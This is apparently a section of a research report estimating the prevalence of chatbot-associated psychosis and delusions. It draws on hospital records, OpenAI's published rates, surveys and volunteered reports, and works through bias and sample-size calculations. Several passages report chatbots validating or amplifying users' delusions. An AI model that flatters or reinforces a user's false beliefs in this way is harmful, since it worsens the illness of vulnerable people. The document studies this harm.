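The 28 cases amount to 0.013% of the patients. Bergson and colleagues sorted them by the four roles that Flathers, Roux and Torous proposed. The chatbot was an amplifier in 18 cases, the object of the delusion in six and a catalyst in three. It was never a coauthor, and one case fitted none of the roles. If the object cases would have occurred anyway, as Torous thinks, only the 21 amplifier and catalyst cases are good candidates for being attributable to chatbots.

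Seventeen of the 28 patients (61%) were in their first psychotic episode, compared with three of the 17 who had used AI for something unrelated. Most of the 17 first-episode patients had needed psychiatric help before, which is consistent with the chatbot being a catalyst in only three cases. At least 14 of them had taken psychiatric medication, since 25 of the 28 patients had done so. Julia Sheffield, one of the researchers, told Psychiatric News that people in early psychosis are "hungry for answers" about what is happening to them, which could make a chatbot's explanations especially influential. Clinicians may also look harder for a trigger when a patient becomes psychotic for the first time.

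Clinicians recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. About 23 of the study's 40 months came after the release, so if the cases had been spread evenly, about 16 would have fallen in that period. The excess is weak evidence that GPT-4o contributed, because by then many more people were using chatbots and clinicians had heard of the problem. Bergson and colleagues say that their design cannot establish causation.

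### The same 28 patients as a share of what?

The 0.013% looks reassuringly small partly because most of the 215,712 patients had no psychotic disorder and so could not have qualified as cases. Other denominators give very different results:

| Denominator | People | Share with "AI psychosis" |
|---|---|---|
| All patients who received mental health care | 215,712 | 0.013% |
| Patients with a psychotic disorder, if they were 5% of all patients | 10,786 | 0.26% |
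| Patients with a psychotic disorder and a relevant note about AI | 73 | 38% |
| Those among the 73 with documented AI use | 45 | 62% |

The 5% is made up, because the paper does not give the number of patients with a psychotic disorder. The paper describes its 0.013% as conditional on a psychosis diagnosis, but it applies that condition only to the 28 cases, not to the patients in the denominator. The 62% is also a poor measure of risk, because clinicians have much more reason to record that a chatbot fed a patient's delusion than to record ordinary use. The most useful denominator would be the number of patients who used chatbots, along with how much they used them, but the records do not contain this information.

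### Does the rate agree with OpenAI's?

Bergson and colleagues write that their Vanderbilt estimate "converges with" OpenAI's estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The figures are not comparable, because the Vanderbilt estimate is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's are shares of users in a week and of messages. The Vanderbilt estimate is close only to OpenAI's share of messages, while the share of users is five times as high.

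Converting the Vanderbilt figure to a weekly rate makes the gap much larger. If each of the 28 patients was ill for eight weeks, about 1.3 were ill in an average week of the 176-week study, or 0.0006% of all the patients. OpenAI's weekly share is about 120 times higher, although psychosis should be more common among people in mental health care than among ChatGPT users in general. Many patients were probably in care for only part of the period, but even if only a tenth were in care in any given week, OpenAI's share would be 12 times higher.

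The two studies counted different things, so neither figure confirms the other, though both could be accurate. OpenAI looked for signs of an emergency in what users wrote, whatever the cause. The Vanderbilt study counted patients only if a clinician had diagnosed a psychotic disorder and had also written about harmful chatbot use.

### What Danish doctors wrote down

Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard did a similar search in the Central Denmark Region, whose psychiatric services cover about 1.4 million people. They searched 10.7 million notes from the records of all 53,974 patients who had contact with those services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings that ChatGPT had suggested, and found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two of the researchers read these notes separately, then agreed that the notes of 38 patients were compatible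 with harm from a chatbot.

Delusions were the main problem for 11 of the 38, suicidal thoughts or self-harm for six, and eating disorders for five. Fewer than five had mania or a related state, but the researchers could not give the exact number because of privacy rules. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that might help their mental health, such as easing loneliness or understanding a diagnosis, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

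The 38 patients are 0.07% of the total, the same percentage as OpenAI's weekly figure for psychosis or mania. The match is a coincidence, because most of the 38 did not have delusions and the Danish study covered almost three years. The 11 patients with delusions are 0.020% of the total, compared with 0.013% at Vanderbilt. With only 11 cases, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.010% to 0.036%, so chance alone could explain the difference. The Danish team also counted delusions in patients with any diagnosis, and its search ended ten months before Vanderbilt's.

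In Aarhus University's *New research*, Østergaard says the study found only "the tip of the iceberg", because nobody had systematically asked the patients about chatbots. The notes do seem to leave out a lot of chatbot use. At the German psychotherapy clinic described earlier, 30% of patients said, when asked directly, that they had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. The Danish notes mentioned chatbots for only 0.23% of patients, a share about 130 times smaller. The German survey was later and its patients had different illnesses, but those differences are unlikely to explain most of the gap.

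The rate of chatbot-related delusions is 0.020% if Danish doctors recorded every case, and about 2.6% if they overlooked these delusions as often as they seem to have overlooked ordinary chatbot use. The true rate is probably well below 2.6%, because doctors have more reason to record a patient's talk of secret messages from a chatbot than ordinary use. Both figures may also overstate the effect of chatbots, since some of the 11 patients might have been just as deluded without one.

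Patients often don't tell their therapists that they use chatbots. In *Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey of people who used chatbots for that purpose, 71 of the 111 respondents in psychological treatment (64%) had not told their therapist. If deluded patients were equally secretive and nobody else told the clinic, the records would contain at most 36% of cases, and the Vanderbilt total would rise from 28 to about 78. Deluded patients could be more secretive, especially if they believe the chatbot has given them a mission. But relatives often come with them to hospital and may tell staff about the chatbot use.

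Østergaard thinks part of the rise in Danish notes about chatbots is due to greater awareness among staff. If a hospital began asking every patient about chatbots, its recorded cases could jump within a month even if nobody's health had changed.

### What clinicians remember

In January 2026 The New York Times reported on the experiences of more than 100 therapists and psychiatrists whose patients had used chatbots. *Clinicians link AI chatbot use to patient destabilization* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises the results, which were mostly negative. A psychologist at Vanderbilt had seen seven patients in a year whose delusions escalated after long conversations with AI. A forensic psychiatrist at the University of California, Davis, had assessed about 30 people charged with violent felonies, and chatbot use had intensified delusional thinking in two of them before the crimes.

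Two in 30 is about 7%, but those 30 were people accused of serious violence whose mental state was in question. The Vanderbilt psychologist's seven patients are more informative because they can be compared with the hospital's records. If all seven were among the 28 cases that the medical centre recorded in more than three years, one clinician saw a quarter of them. Colleagues may have referred such patients to this psychologist. If they didn't, the overlap suggests that the record search missed many cases.

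Torous had the opposite experience. He told Harvard that he and his colleagues were not seeing people come to hospital saying "AI caused this", and that he felt comfortable calling catalyst cases very rare. Someone in the middle of a delusion would seldom say AI caused it. But his experience also fits the Vanderbilt rate of 0.013%, or about one case in 7,700 patients. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, about half of psychiatrists with 500 patients each would never have seen a case.

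In January and February 2026, the Society of Digital Psychiatry asked its members whether they had treated patients whose beliefs or symptoms had been influenced by AI. Of the 93 who answered, 31 (33%) are recorded as having encountered such a person. But JMIR Publications' *The Society of Digital Psychiatry AI Psychosis Survey Results* (2026) describes the 33% as the share who had met someone *using* AI for mental health purposes, either directly or through a close colleague. Most members probably answered the question as it was asked, because 33% would be surprisingly low for mere use. In an American Psychological Association survey of more than 1,200 psychologists, reported in Scientific American's *1 in 3 psychologists say their patients use AI*, as many as 77% said that their patients used AI.

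The share of clinicians who have seen a case can be much higher than the share of patients affected, because each clinician treats many patients. If cases are spread randomly among clinicians, and a third have seen at least one, the average is about 0.4 cases per clinician (−ln(2/3) ≈ 0.405). If each clinician had treated 300 patients in the period, about 0.14% of patients would be affected, or ten times the Vanderbilt rate. The 300 is invented, and the result is probably too high. Members of a digital psychiatry society are more likely than most clinicians to ask about chatbots, and if they counted colleagues' cases, their answers cover many more than 300 patients each. "Influenced" could also include a patient whom a chatbot had only made more anxious.

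### Surveys of the general public

A survey of a representative sample could reach people who never see a psychiatrist, but the large American polls of 2026 did not ask about delusions. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 3,488 adults in June and found that a quarter used chatbots to diagnose symptoms. According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Americans skeptical of AI chatbots for mental health support* (2026), 39% of the adults surveyed thought that chatbots do more to hurt than to help people who use them for loneliness, while 19% thought the reverse. These are opinions about other people, and respondents could hold them without having met anyone harmed by a chatbot.

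YouGov's *Americans are increasingly concerned about AI exacerbating mental health problems* comes slightly closer, finding that 6% of Americans had used AI for therapy, 14% had talked to it for companionship, and 1% had formed a deep emotional bond with a chatbot. The last figure could help estimate exposure, but it is so small that careless answers could account for much of it, as in the cult surveys.

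A British poll did ask about psychosis, but its result shows why such a question is hard to use. In late 2025, the polling company Censuswide surveyed a nationally representative sample of 2,000 people aged 16 or over. Mental Health UK's *Over one in three using AI Chatbots for mental health support* reports that 37% had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these, 11% said that chatbots had "triggered or worsened symptoms of psychosis, such as hallucinations or delusions".

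Taken literally, that means about 4% of British adults, or more than two million people. It would be about 150 times the share of people who have a first psychotic episode in a year, and more than the 3% of Finns who had ever had a psychotic disorder. Some respondents may have had milder symptoms, but hospitals would surely have noticed a problem anywhere near that size.

Very different harms got nearly the same share of answers in the poll, so some respondents were probably ticking boxes without much thought. Of the same users, 11% said that chatbots had given them harmful information about suicide, 9% that chatbots had triggered self-harm or suicidal thoughts, and 11% that chatbots had made them more anxious or depressed. Feeling more anxious or depressed ought to be much more common than psychosis. Other respondents may have misunderstood the question about psychosis, since "hallucination"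 is also the usual word for a chatbot's invented facts.

Buck and Maheux found similarly high rates of agreement among young Americans. Of 846 users of generative AI, 100 (12%) agreed that AI helped them make sense of secret messages intended only for them. A psychiatrist who heard a patient say this with conviction would suspect a delusion of reference, but agreeing with it in an online questionnaire is much weaker evidence.

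### Asking people about everyone they know

Scott Alexander tried to avoid some of these problems by asking readers of Astral Codex Ten about other people as well as themselves. He did not say in advance what the survey was about, so readers who had seen a case had no more reason than others to take part. Of the 4,156 respondents, 1.7% said that they, a family member, a co-worker or one of their 100 closest friends had shown signs of AI psychosis.

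Epidemiologists call this approach the *network scale-up method*, though Alexander does not use the name. They use it to count groups that are hard to survey directly, such as people who inject drugs. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

share affected ≈ cases that respondents know of / (number of respondents × average number of people each knows)

Alexander assumed that each respondent had 50 relatives and co-workers as well as the 100 friends. The 4,156 respondents therefore had 623,400 people close to them, and they reported 77 cases, or about 1 in 8,000. Chatbots had been popular for only about a year, so he treated this as a yearly rate and rounded it to 1 in 10,000.

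The estimate depends heavily on the guess of 150 people per respondent, which Alexander checked by asking how many people close to the respondents had an identical twin and how many were called Michael. The survey implied that 0.3% of people had an identical twin, against a known rate of 0.4%, and that 1.2% of Americans were called Michael, against 1.3%. The answers would match the known rates if respondents were thinking of about 113 to 138 people each, which suggests that 150 was slightly too high.

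The checks show that readers could count their friends reasonably well, but not that they could spot a delusion. Nearly everyone knows a close friend's first name. A friend who secretly believes that ChatGPT has chosen him for a mission may tell nobody, and Alexander accepts that his method finds only cases severe enough for friends to notice. Friends can also see delusions where there are none. Of the 66 descriptions clear enough to classify, Alexander judged that six did not involve psychosis, including some about people who treated AI as a romantic partner. He sorted the other 60 into four groups:

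| What the respondent described | Cases |
|---|---|
| Already had a psychotic illness | 19 |
| Had another major risk factor, such as drug use or an obsession with conspiracy theories | 19 |
| No known risk factor; adopted odd ideas but otherwise remained mostly normal | 16 |
| No known risk factor; became fully psychotic | 6 |

The last group is a tenth of the 60, so Alexander put the yearly rate of full psychosis in people without known risk factors at 1 in 100,000. This estimate is based on only six people, and no doctor examined them for the survey. Some may have had a risk factor that their friend did not know about or did not mention. At Vanderbilt, where clinicians had the patients' histories, the chatbot was a catalyst in three of 28 cases, which is also about a tenth. The similarity is encouraging, but both studies had so few cases that the true shares could easily differ by a factor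 of three.

Changing one assumption at a time shows how far Alexander's estimate can move:

| Assumption | Rate |
|---|---|
| Alexander's own figures, before rounding | 1 in 8,100 |
| Each respondent was thinking of 113 people | 1 in 6,100 |
| Friends notice only half of all cases | 1 in 4,000 |
| The cases built up over two years instead of one | 1 in 16,000 a year |
| Only half of these people use chatbots, and the rate is per user | 1 in 4,000 |
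| Only people without known risk factors who became fully psychotic | 1 in 89,000 |

Most of these changes move the estimate by a factor of two or less, but changing the definition moves it by a factor of eleven. Alexander's broad figure is roughly the share of people who developed or deepened a delusion, or picked up some strange ideas, over a vaguely defined period of about a year. It is not really the incidence of psychosis, because almost a third of the people his readers described were psychotic before they used AI.

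Alexander considered whether he had counted some cases twice because his readers' social circles might overlap. This would not bias the estimate as long as he also counted unaffected people twice. A bigger problem is that his readers' friends may be unusual. His readers use AI more than most people, but they are also richer and better educated, and he could not tell which difference mattered more. He offered the number only as an order-of-magnitude estimate.

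The narrow rate, about 1 per 100,000 people a year, is 4% of the ordinary rate of first psychotic episodes. The broad rate, about 12 per 100,000, is nearly half the ordinary rate, but most of the people it includes were already ill or might never need hospital care.

### Collections without a denominator

The largest published collection of individual accounts comes from a support group, the Human Line Project, which invited people to report harm through its website. *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 185 of these reports, sent between August 2025 and February 2026. Affected people wrote 95 of them, and relatives, partners, friends and others wrote 90. Pairs of clinically experienced raters found clear descriptions of delusions in 102 reports (55%). In about half of those, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs.

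The 55% is a share of people who chose to report harm, so it does not give any user's chance of becoming deluded. The collection can support only a minimum rate. Dividing the 102 cases by the 900 million weekly ChatGPT users whom Morrin and colleagues mention gives about one in nine million, which is far too low to be useful. The count of 102 is also uncertain, because the raters initially disagreed about delusions in roughly 54 of the 185 reports. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect.

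Collections like this can show what delusions are about and roughly how long symptoms last, which a rate does not. The most common theme among people with delusions was that AI is conscious (46%), and grandiose beliefs were more common than persecutory ones. A new survey of psychotic experiences should therefore include a question about belief in conscious machines. Symptoms lasted a median of four months in the 84 reports that gave a duration, but some of those people were still ill when they wrote, so the true median is probably longer.

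Using the reports to decide who is susceptible is much riskier. Only 11 of the 185 people (5.9%) had an earlier diagnosis of a psychotic disorder, compared with 19 of Alexander's 60 cases (32%) who had a psychotic illness beforehand. If 3% of all users have had such an illness, as in Finland, these people are about twice as likely as others to be affected based on the reports, but about 15 times as likely based on Alexander's cases.

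Much of the difference probably comes from who reports. A family that has lived with schizophrenia for years may attribute a new episode to the illness, while a family with no such history looks for another cause and blames the chatbot. Missing information also lowers the 5.9%. The form for relatives and friends did not ask about earlier diagnoses, and only 3.3% of their reports mentioned a psychotic disorder, compared with 8.4% of reports from affected people themselves.

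The dates are misleading for a similar reason. Most of the 86 reports that gave a start date for the harm put it between April and September 2025. The form opened in August, and people were most likely to report something recent, so the clustering may not be due to the flattering version of GPT-4o released during that period. Morrin and colleagues say the reports should serve as an early warning and not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

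The size of the support group is even less informative. Michigan Public (2026) reported in January that the Human Line had about 200 members, a mix of people who had been through a delusional episode and friends or relatives. Several members may have joined because of the same person, and people who still believe the chatbot have no reason to join. The group also ran the form that produced the 185 reports, so adding the two numbers would probably count many people twice.

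A tally of published case reports would count every case equally, hiding differences in how much the chatbot mattered. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* describes the chatbot as one of several factors in the patient's illness, not the main cause. In the case of the student who thought he could predict the stock market, there was no other obvious cause.

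## Which figures can be combined, with a worked estimate

Multiplying or adding the rates for cult involvement, folie à deux and celebrity worship doesn't give a meaningful estimate. With rates of 1% for cult involvement, 2% for folie à deux and 5% for pathological attachment to a celebrity, all rounded for illustration, and a billion chatbot users, multiplying everything together gives 10,000 people. Adding the rates first gives 8% of users, or 80 million people, which is 8,000 times as many.

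The product, 10,000, would be the number of users who had joined a cult, shared a companion's delusion and worshipped a celebrity, if the three conditions were independent. Nobody thinks a person needs all three to become deluded while using a chatbot. The sum, 80 million, would be the number with at least one of the conditions, if nobody had more than one. But the 1% is a lifetime share of the population, the 2% is a share of psychiatric admissions and the 5% is the share of people who score high on a questionnaire, so the sum doesn't describe any single population or period. Adding a fourth trait, such as a belief in astrology held by 10% of people, would cut the product to 1,000 and raise the sum to 180 million without any change in the users.

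Rates can be multiplied when each one applies only to the people counted in the previous one. For example, the share of users who have long personal conversations can be multiplied by the share of *those* users who become deluded within a year. Rates for groups with no members in common can be added if they share the same outcome, population and period.

### What each source can supply

The table shows how the main sources do on the five checks. Each figure is judged by its most plausible use, so a psychosis survey from before ChatGPT passes the exposure check as an estimate of a background rate or of the size of a vulnerable group.

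| Figure | Outcome | Exposure | Population | Period | Ascertainment | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First psychotic episodes, Jongsma and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Usable as a number, for the background rate |
| Lifetime psychotic disorder, Perälä and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Usable as a number, for past or present illness |
| Clinical high-risk state, Salazar de Pablo and colleagues | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Usable as a number, for young adults |
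| Psychotic experiences, McGrath and colleagues | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Usable only to identify risk factors |
| Folie à deux as a share of admissions, StatPearls | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | Unusable |
| Cult membership surveys, 1982–2025 | No | No | Partly | Partly | No | Unusable |
| Workshop recruits, Barker and Galanter | Partly | No | No | Partly | Yes | Usable only to identify risk factors |
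| Celebrity attachment, Zsila and colleagues | No | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Usable only to identify risk factors |
| Young adults' chatbot use, Buck and Maheux | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | Usable only to identify risk factors |
| Four-week ChatGPT trial, Fang and colleagues | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Usable only to identify risk factors |
| Persuasion experiments, Hackenburg and Velez | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Unusable |
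| Weekly signs in ChatGPT, OpenAI | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Usable as a number, for signs only |
| Claude conversations, *Who's in Charge?* | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | Usable only to identify risk factors |
| Vanderbilt records, Bergson and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Usable as a lower bound, for that centre's patients |
| Danish records, Olsen and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | Partly | No | Usable as a lower bound, for that region's patients |
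| Readers' friends and relatives, Astral Codex Ten | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Usable as a number, to an order of magnitude |
| Volunteered reports, Morrin and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Usable only to identify risk factors |
| Digital psychiatry survey, JMIR Publications | No | Partly | No | No | No | Unusable |
| British poll, Mental Health UK | No | Yes | Yes | No | No | Unusable |

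A lower bound applies only to the group it came from. Multiplying Vanderbilt's 0.013% by 800 million users gives 104,000 people, but this is not a valid estimate, because the rate came from people receiving mental health care and most users are not receiving it.

The usable figures measure three different things: how many users have a known vulnerability to psychosis, how many show signs of it in a given week, and how many fall ill in a year because of a chatbot. The estimates below use the 800 million weekly ChatGPT users of autumn 2025, when OpenAI published its rates. Every total would be one and a half times as large for the 1.2 billion users that DoNews reported in December 2026, if the rates have not changed.

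### Users with a known vulnerability to psychosis

| | Who counts as vulnerable | Share | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | People with a psychotic disorder, at the Chinese prevalence | 0.46% | 3.7 million |
| Middle | People who have ever had a psychotic disorder, at the Finnish rate | 3.06% | 24 million |
| High | The middle group plus people at clinical high risk | 4.76% | 38 million |

Adding the two rates in the last row is reasonable because clinicians use the high-risk category for people who have not yet had a psychotic disorder, so the groups should hardly overlap. The total is still probably too high, because the 1.7% figure for high risk comes mostly from adolescents and young adults.

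Multiplying these shares by the number of users assumes that vulnerable people are as likely as anyone else to use ChatGPT. The survey by Buck and Maheux supports this for use in general but not for heavy use. In the survey, 22.0% of users at elevated risk used chatbots several times a day, compared with 13.4% of all users. If 22.0% of the 24 million people in the middle row did the same, about 5.4 million of them would be heavy users, compared with 3.3 million at the general rate.

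The total depends most on how vulnerability is defined. The definition changes it by a factor of ten between the low and high rows. The questionnaire cut-off that put 28% of young Americans at elevated risk would raise the total to 224 million, but none of these totals is an estimate of how many people are susceptible.

### Users showing signs in a week

| | Assumption | Share | Users |
|---|---|---|---|
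| Low | The classifier has 80% sensitivity and 99.95% specificity | 0.025% | 200,000 |
| Middle | OpenAI's published figure is correct | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| High | The classifier has 50% sensitivity and 99.99% specificity | 0.120% | 960,000 |

The low and high rows come from taking 0.07% as the share that OpenAI's system flagged and correcting it with two of the invented pairs of error rates from the Rogan–Gladen example. The result depends mostly on specificity. Rounding has a much smaller effect, because a published 0.07% could be anything from 0.065% to 0.075%, or 520,000 to 600,000 people.

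Au Yeung and colleagues also give the figure of 560,000, but note that nobody can tell whether these users have psychosis or AI-associated delusions.

### Attributable cases in a year

At 27 first episodes of psychosis per 100,000 people a year, 800 million users would have 216,000 first episodes without any effect from chatbots. The number of extra cases depends on the *relative risk*, which is the users' risk divided by the risk the same people would have without chatbots:

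extra cases = expected cases × (relative risk − 1)

| | Assumed relative risk | Extra cases among 800 million | Extra cases among 1.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.01 | 2,160 | 3,240 |
| Middle | 1.1 | 21,600 | 32,400 |
| High | 1.5 | 108,000 | 162,000 |

Nobody has measured this relative risk. The three values are assumptions, and the middle one is no more likely to be right than the others. A value below 1 is also possible if chatbots persuade enough people to seek help early.

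Known risk factors give a sense of scale. Jongsma and colleagues found that men develop psychotic disorders at 1.44 times the rate of women, so a relative risk of 1.5 would mean that chatbots matter slightly more than sex does, on average across everyone who uses ChatGPT in a week. That seems large for a product that many people use for recipes and homework. But an average can hide a much greater risk in a small group. If only heavy personal use is harmful, and heavy users would otherwise have the same risk as everyone else, then

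average relative risk = 1 + *h* × (*R* − 1)

where *h* is the share of users with heavy personal use and *R* is their relative risk. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) cites an estimate that 8% of British adults use AI for emotional purposes each week. If the same were true of 8% of ChatGPT users, an average of 1.1 would mean that their risk was 2.25 times the ordinary one. If the harm were confined to 1% of users, their risk would have to be 11 times the ordinary one.

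The high scenario's 1.5 would require a relative risk of 7.25 in the 8%. That is higher than the nearly fivefold risk that *Mental health consequences of contemporary cannabis use in Europe* reports for daily cannabis users in cities such as London and Amsterdam, where strong products dominate the market. This makes 1.5 look unlikely but can't rule it out.

These totals leave out any worsening of existing illness, which could be the larger effect. In most of the Vanderbilt cases, the chatbot amplified existing symptoms. Suppose 3.7 million users have a psychotic disorder, as in the low row of the vulnerability estimate, and that one in ten would relapse in a year without chatbots. If chatbots raised the relapse rate by 10%, they would cause 37,000 extra relapses, compared with 21,600 extra first episodes at the same relative risk. The one-in-ten relapse rate is invented, so these relapses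 don't belong in the table.

### Why 560,000 a week and 8,000 a year can both be right

Scott Alexander's survey for Astral Codex Ten gave yearly rates of 1 in 10,000 for a loose definition of AI psychosis and 1 in 100,000 for a strict one. Applied to 800 million people, those rates give 80,000 and 8,000 cases a year. OpenAI's figure implies 560,000 people in a week. The weekly number should be smaller than the yearly one if both counted the same thing, but they differ in outcome, period and cause.

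OpenAI looked for possible signs of psychosis or mania in what users wrote, while Alexander counted people whose friends, relatives or co-workers had noticed AI psychosis. The strict rate includes only those who became fully psychotic with no known risk factor. OpenAI's figure includes anyone who showed signs that week, even if they had been ill for years, whereas Alexander tried to estimate new cases. OpenAI also counted signs whatever their cause, but Alexander's respondents had to connect the illness with AI.

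As an illustration, if each case lasted four months, Alexander's rates of 80,000 and 8,000 new cases a year would mean about 27,000 and 2,700 people ill at any moment. These are roughly 5% and 0.5% of OpenAI's 560,000. Existing illness could easily account for the rest, since even the low estimate is 3.7 million users with a psychotic disorder. False alarms, role-play and episodes that friends never noticed could also contribute.

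The strict rate also allows a rough estimate of the relative risk. If chatbots caused all 8,000 cases, those cases would add 3.7% to the expected 216,000, for a relative risk of about 1.04. Because the rate is based on only six people, sampling error alone means the true value could be anywhere from about 1.01 to 1.08. It could also be lower if some of the six would have fallen ill anyway, or higher because the strict definition excludes everyone with a known risk factor.

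### Carrying the ranges through

Gustafson and McCandless (2010), in *Probabilistic Approaches to Better Quantifying the Results of Epidemiologic Studies*, point out that an ordinary statistical analysis accounts for random sampling error but not for systematic errors such as selection bias and mismeasurement. The 95% confidence interval for the pooled incidence of psychosis runs from 22.0 to 31.7 per 100,000, which would put expected cases between 176,000 and 254,000, a factor of 1.4. But Jongsma and colleagues calculated that at least 98.5% of the variation between studies could not be explained by chance, so the interval describes an average across very different places. Local rates range from 6.3 to 90.0 per 100,000, a factor of 14. The assumed excess risk ranges from 1% to 50%, a factor of 50, so it adds the most uncertainty to the estimate of attributable cases, even if the background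 rate is as uncertain as the local rates suggest.

The simplest way to include the inputs' uncertainty in the estimate is to multiply all the low inputs together, then all the high ones. With the pooled confidence interval, this gives a range of 1,760 to 127,000 extra cases. The range becomes too wide when there are many independent inputs, because they are unlikely to all be at their extremes at once.

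*Multiple-bias analysis as a technique to address systematic error* describes a simulation method. Researchers list the biases they expect, give each one a range of plausible sizes, and then recalculate the result thousands of times, each time using sizes drawn at random from those ranges.

Suppose that the expected number of cases centres on 216,000, with the same proportional uncertainty as the pooled rate. Suppose also that the excess risk lies between 1% and 50%, and that a value between 1% and 2% is as likely as one between 10% and 20%. The median simulated result is then about 15,000 extra cases, and nine in ten results fall between about 2,600 and 89,000. If every percentage point between 1% and 50% is equally likely instead, the median is about 55,000. The two simulations differ only in how they spread the probability across that range of excess risk, so anyone who publishes such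 an estimate should also publish the assumptions behind it.

A simulation also has to account for correlations between inputs. If a classifier's sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other, drawing them separately will produce combinations that no real classifier has. Vulnerability and heavy use also need to be drawn together. The error rates usually can't be estimated from the data being corrected. *Quantitative bias analysis for mismeasured variables in health research* says that researchers have to get them from other sources, usually validation studies. No such study is public for OpenAI's weekly figure.

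OpenAI's three weekly shares, 0.07%, 0.15% and 0.15%, can't simply be added, because they include some of the same people. The share of people in at least one group must be between the largest share, 0.15%, and the sum, 0.37%, or 1.2 million to 3 million people. If the groups were independent, the total would be almost at the top of that range, because few people would show two rare signs by coincidence. But distress probably makes several of these signs more likely at once, so the true number should be lower.

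For the same reason, the three worked estimates can't be added together. A user with schizophrenia who relapses after weeks of chatbot use could be counted in both the vulnerability estimate and the weekly estimate.

### Combining sources with different biases

When no single source is reliable, researchers can compare several that are likely to be wrong for different reasons, a method called *triangulation*. *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* lists minimum criteria: researchers should use at least two approaches with unrelated biases, address the same causal question with each, consider the length and timing of exposure, and state each bias and, where possible, its direction. Ideally, some biases run in opposite directions, so the truth probably lies between the results.

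By these criteria, the agreement that Bergson and colleagues see between their rate and OpenAI's is not triangulation, because neither figure measures an effect of chatbots. Alexander's survey and the Vanderbilt records are a better pair. Both suggest that about a tenth of cases involve people with no apparent earlier problem. But both depend on someone noticing the illness and connecting it with a chatbot, so news coverage could raise both counts. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) describes triangulation mainly as something researchers plan in advance, choosing approaches that complement one another, so comparing existing figures is a weaker exercise.

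Researchers can also adjust each source for its biases before combining them. *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis* (Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues, 2009) distinguishes lack of rigour, which makes a study wrong about its own subjects, from lack of relevance, which makes it wrong about the people of interest. For the chatbot figures, poor identification of cases is mostly a problem of rigour, while mismatches in outcome, exposure, population and period are problems of relevance. Turner and colleagues reanalysed eight studies of a treatment given during pregnancy, only one of which was a randomised trial. Adjusting for bias moved the combined estimate by about 10% and almost tripled its variance, which would make a confidence interval about 1.7 times as wide.

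In *Routine Antenatal Anti-D Prophylaxis in Women Who Are Rh(D) Negative*, expert assessors estimated the size of each bias. They discussed each study, then separately marked a range for each bias, which they thought was twice as likely to contain the true value as to miss it. They also decided whether a bias could reverse the direction of the effect or only change its size.

A similar panel could estimate how many cases the Vanderbilt records missed. If it judged that clinicians had recorded between 10% and 50% of cases, the 28 recorded patients would imply a total of 56 to 280. Those percentages are invented, and a validation study would be better than a panel. *Data Quality in Electronic Health Record Research* describes a method in which researchers establish the true diagnosis for some patients, model how well the records predict it, and then simulate the true diagnoses of the rest many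 times.

Some methods also give less weight to weaker studies. *A Review of Methods for Research Synthesis* describes a scheme by Spiegelhalter and Best that gives a randomised trial a weight of 1, a registry study 0.5 and a case series 0.2. But weighting can't correct for studies that measured different things. OpenAI's 0.07% covers a week of ChatGPT use and Vanderbilt's 0.013% covers three years of psychiatric care, so their equal average of about 0.04% isn't an estimate of either.

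### Coercive influence needs its own estimate

None of the three estimates covers coercive influence. It can occur without delusions, so psychosis rates provide neither a background rate nor a vulnerable group for it. Cult surveys don't provide a usable rate either. Langone's estimate of cult recruitment, about 33 per 100,000 Americans a year, would give 264,000 cases a year among 800 million users, but it fails the checks on outcome, exposure and ascertainment. *Who's in Charge?* comes closer to covering coercive influence, with dependence and collapsed support in perhaps 0.064% of conversations, but that share can't be converted into a number of people.

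The available evidence therefore doesn't support any estimate of how many people are susceptible to coercive influence. Someone who needs a figure anyway, for example to plan a helpline, could use the 0.15% of weekly users, or 1.2 million people, who showed possible signs of heightened attachment to ChatGPT, but should say that it meets a lower standard of evidence than the psychosis estimates. The figure comes from one week on one service, and its error rates are unknown. It is neither an upper nor a lower bound, because it includes people who could still reject the chatbot's advice and misses people who obey a chatbot without being attached to it.

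## The monitoring data that would be needed

A measured relative risk of psychosis among chatbot users would replace the assumed values in the worked estimate. Because psychosis is rare, measuring the relative risk would take a very large or well-designed study.

### How many people a study needs

Suppose that researchers compare two equally large groups, only one of which uses chatbots. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level. The number of first episodes they need in the group without chatbots is approximately

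*d* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 + 1/*R*) / (ln *R*)²

Here *R* is the relative risk, 1.96 corresponds to the 5% significance level and 0.84 to the 80% power. The chatbot group then has *R* times as many episodes. The table gives the totals for the three relative risks in the worked estimate, at an ordinary rate of 27 per 100,000 a year:

| Relative risk | First episodes needed | Person-years needed |
|---|---|---|
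| 1.01 | 317,000 | 1.2 billion |
| 1.1 | 3,460 | 12 million |
| 1.5 | 200 | 590,000 |

Detecting a 10% rise therefore requires following about 12 million people for a year. Far fewer are needed if researchers know who uses chatbots heavily. As the worked estimate showed, an average relative risk of 1.1 could come from a relative risk of 2.25 in only 8% of users. Comparing that 8% with everyone else would take about 290,000 person-years and fewer than 90 onsets. Recording how long people talk to chatbots, and about what, is more useful than adding millions of participants.

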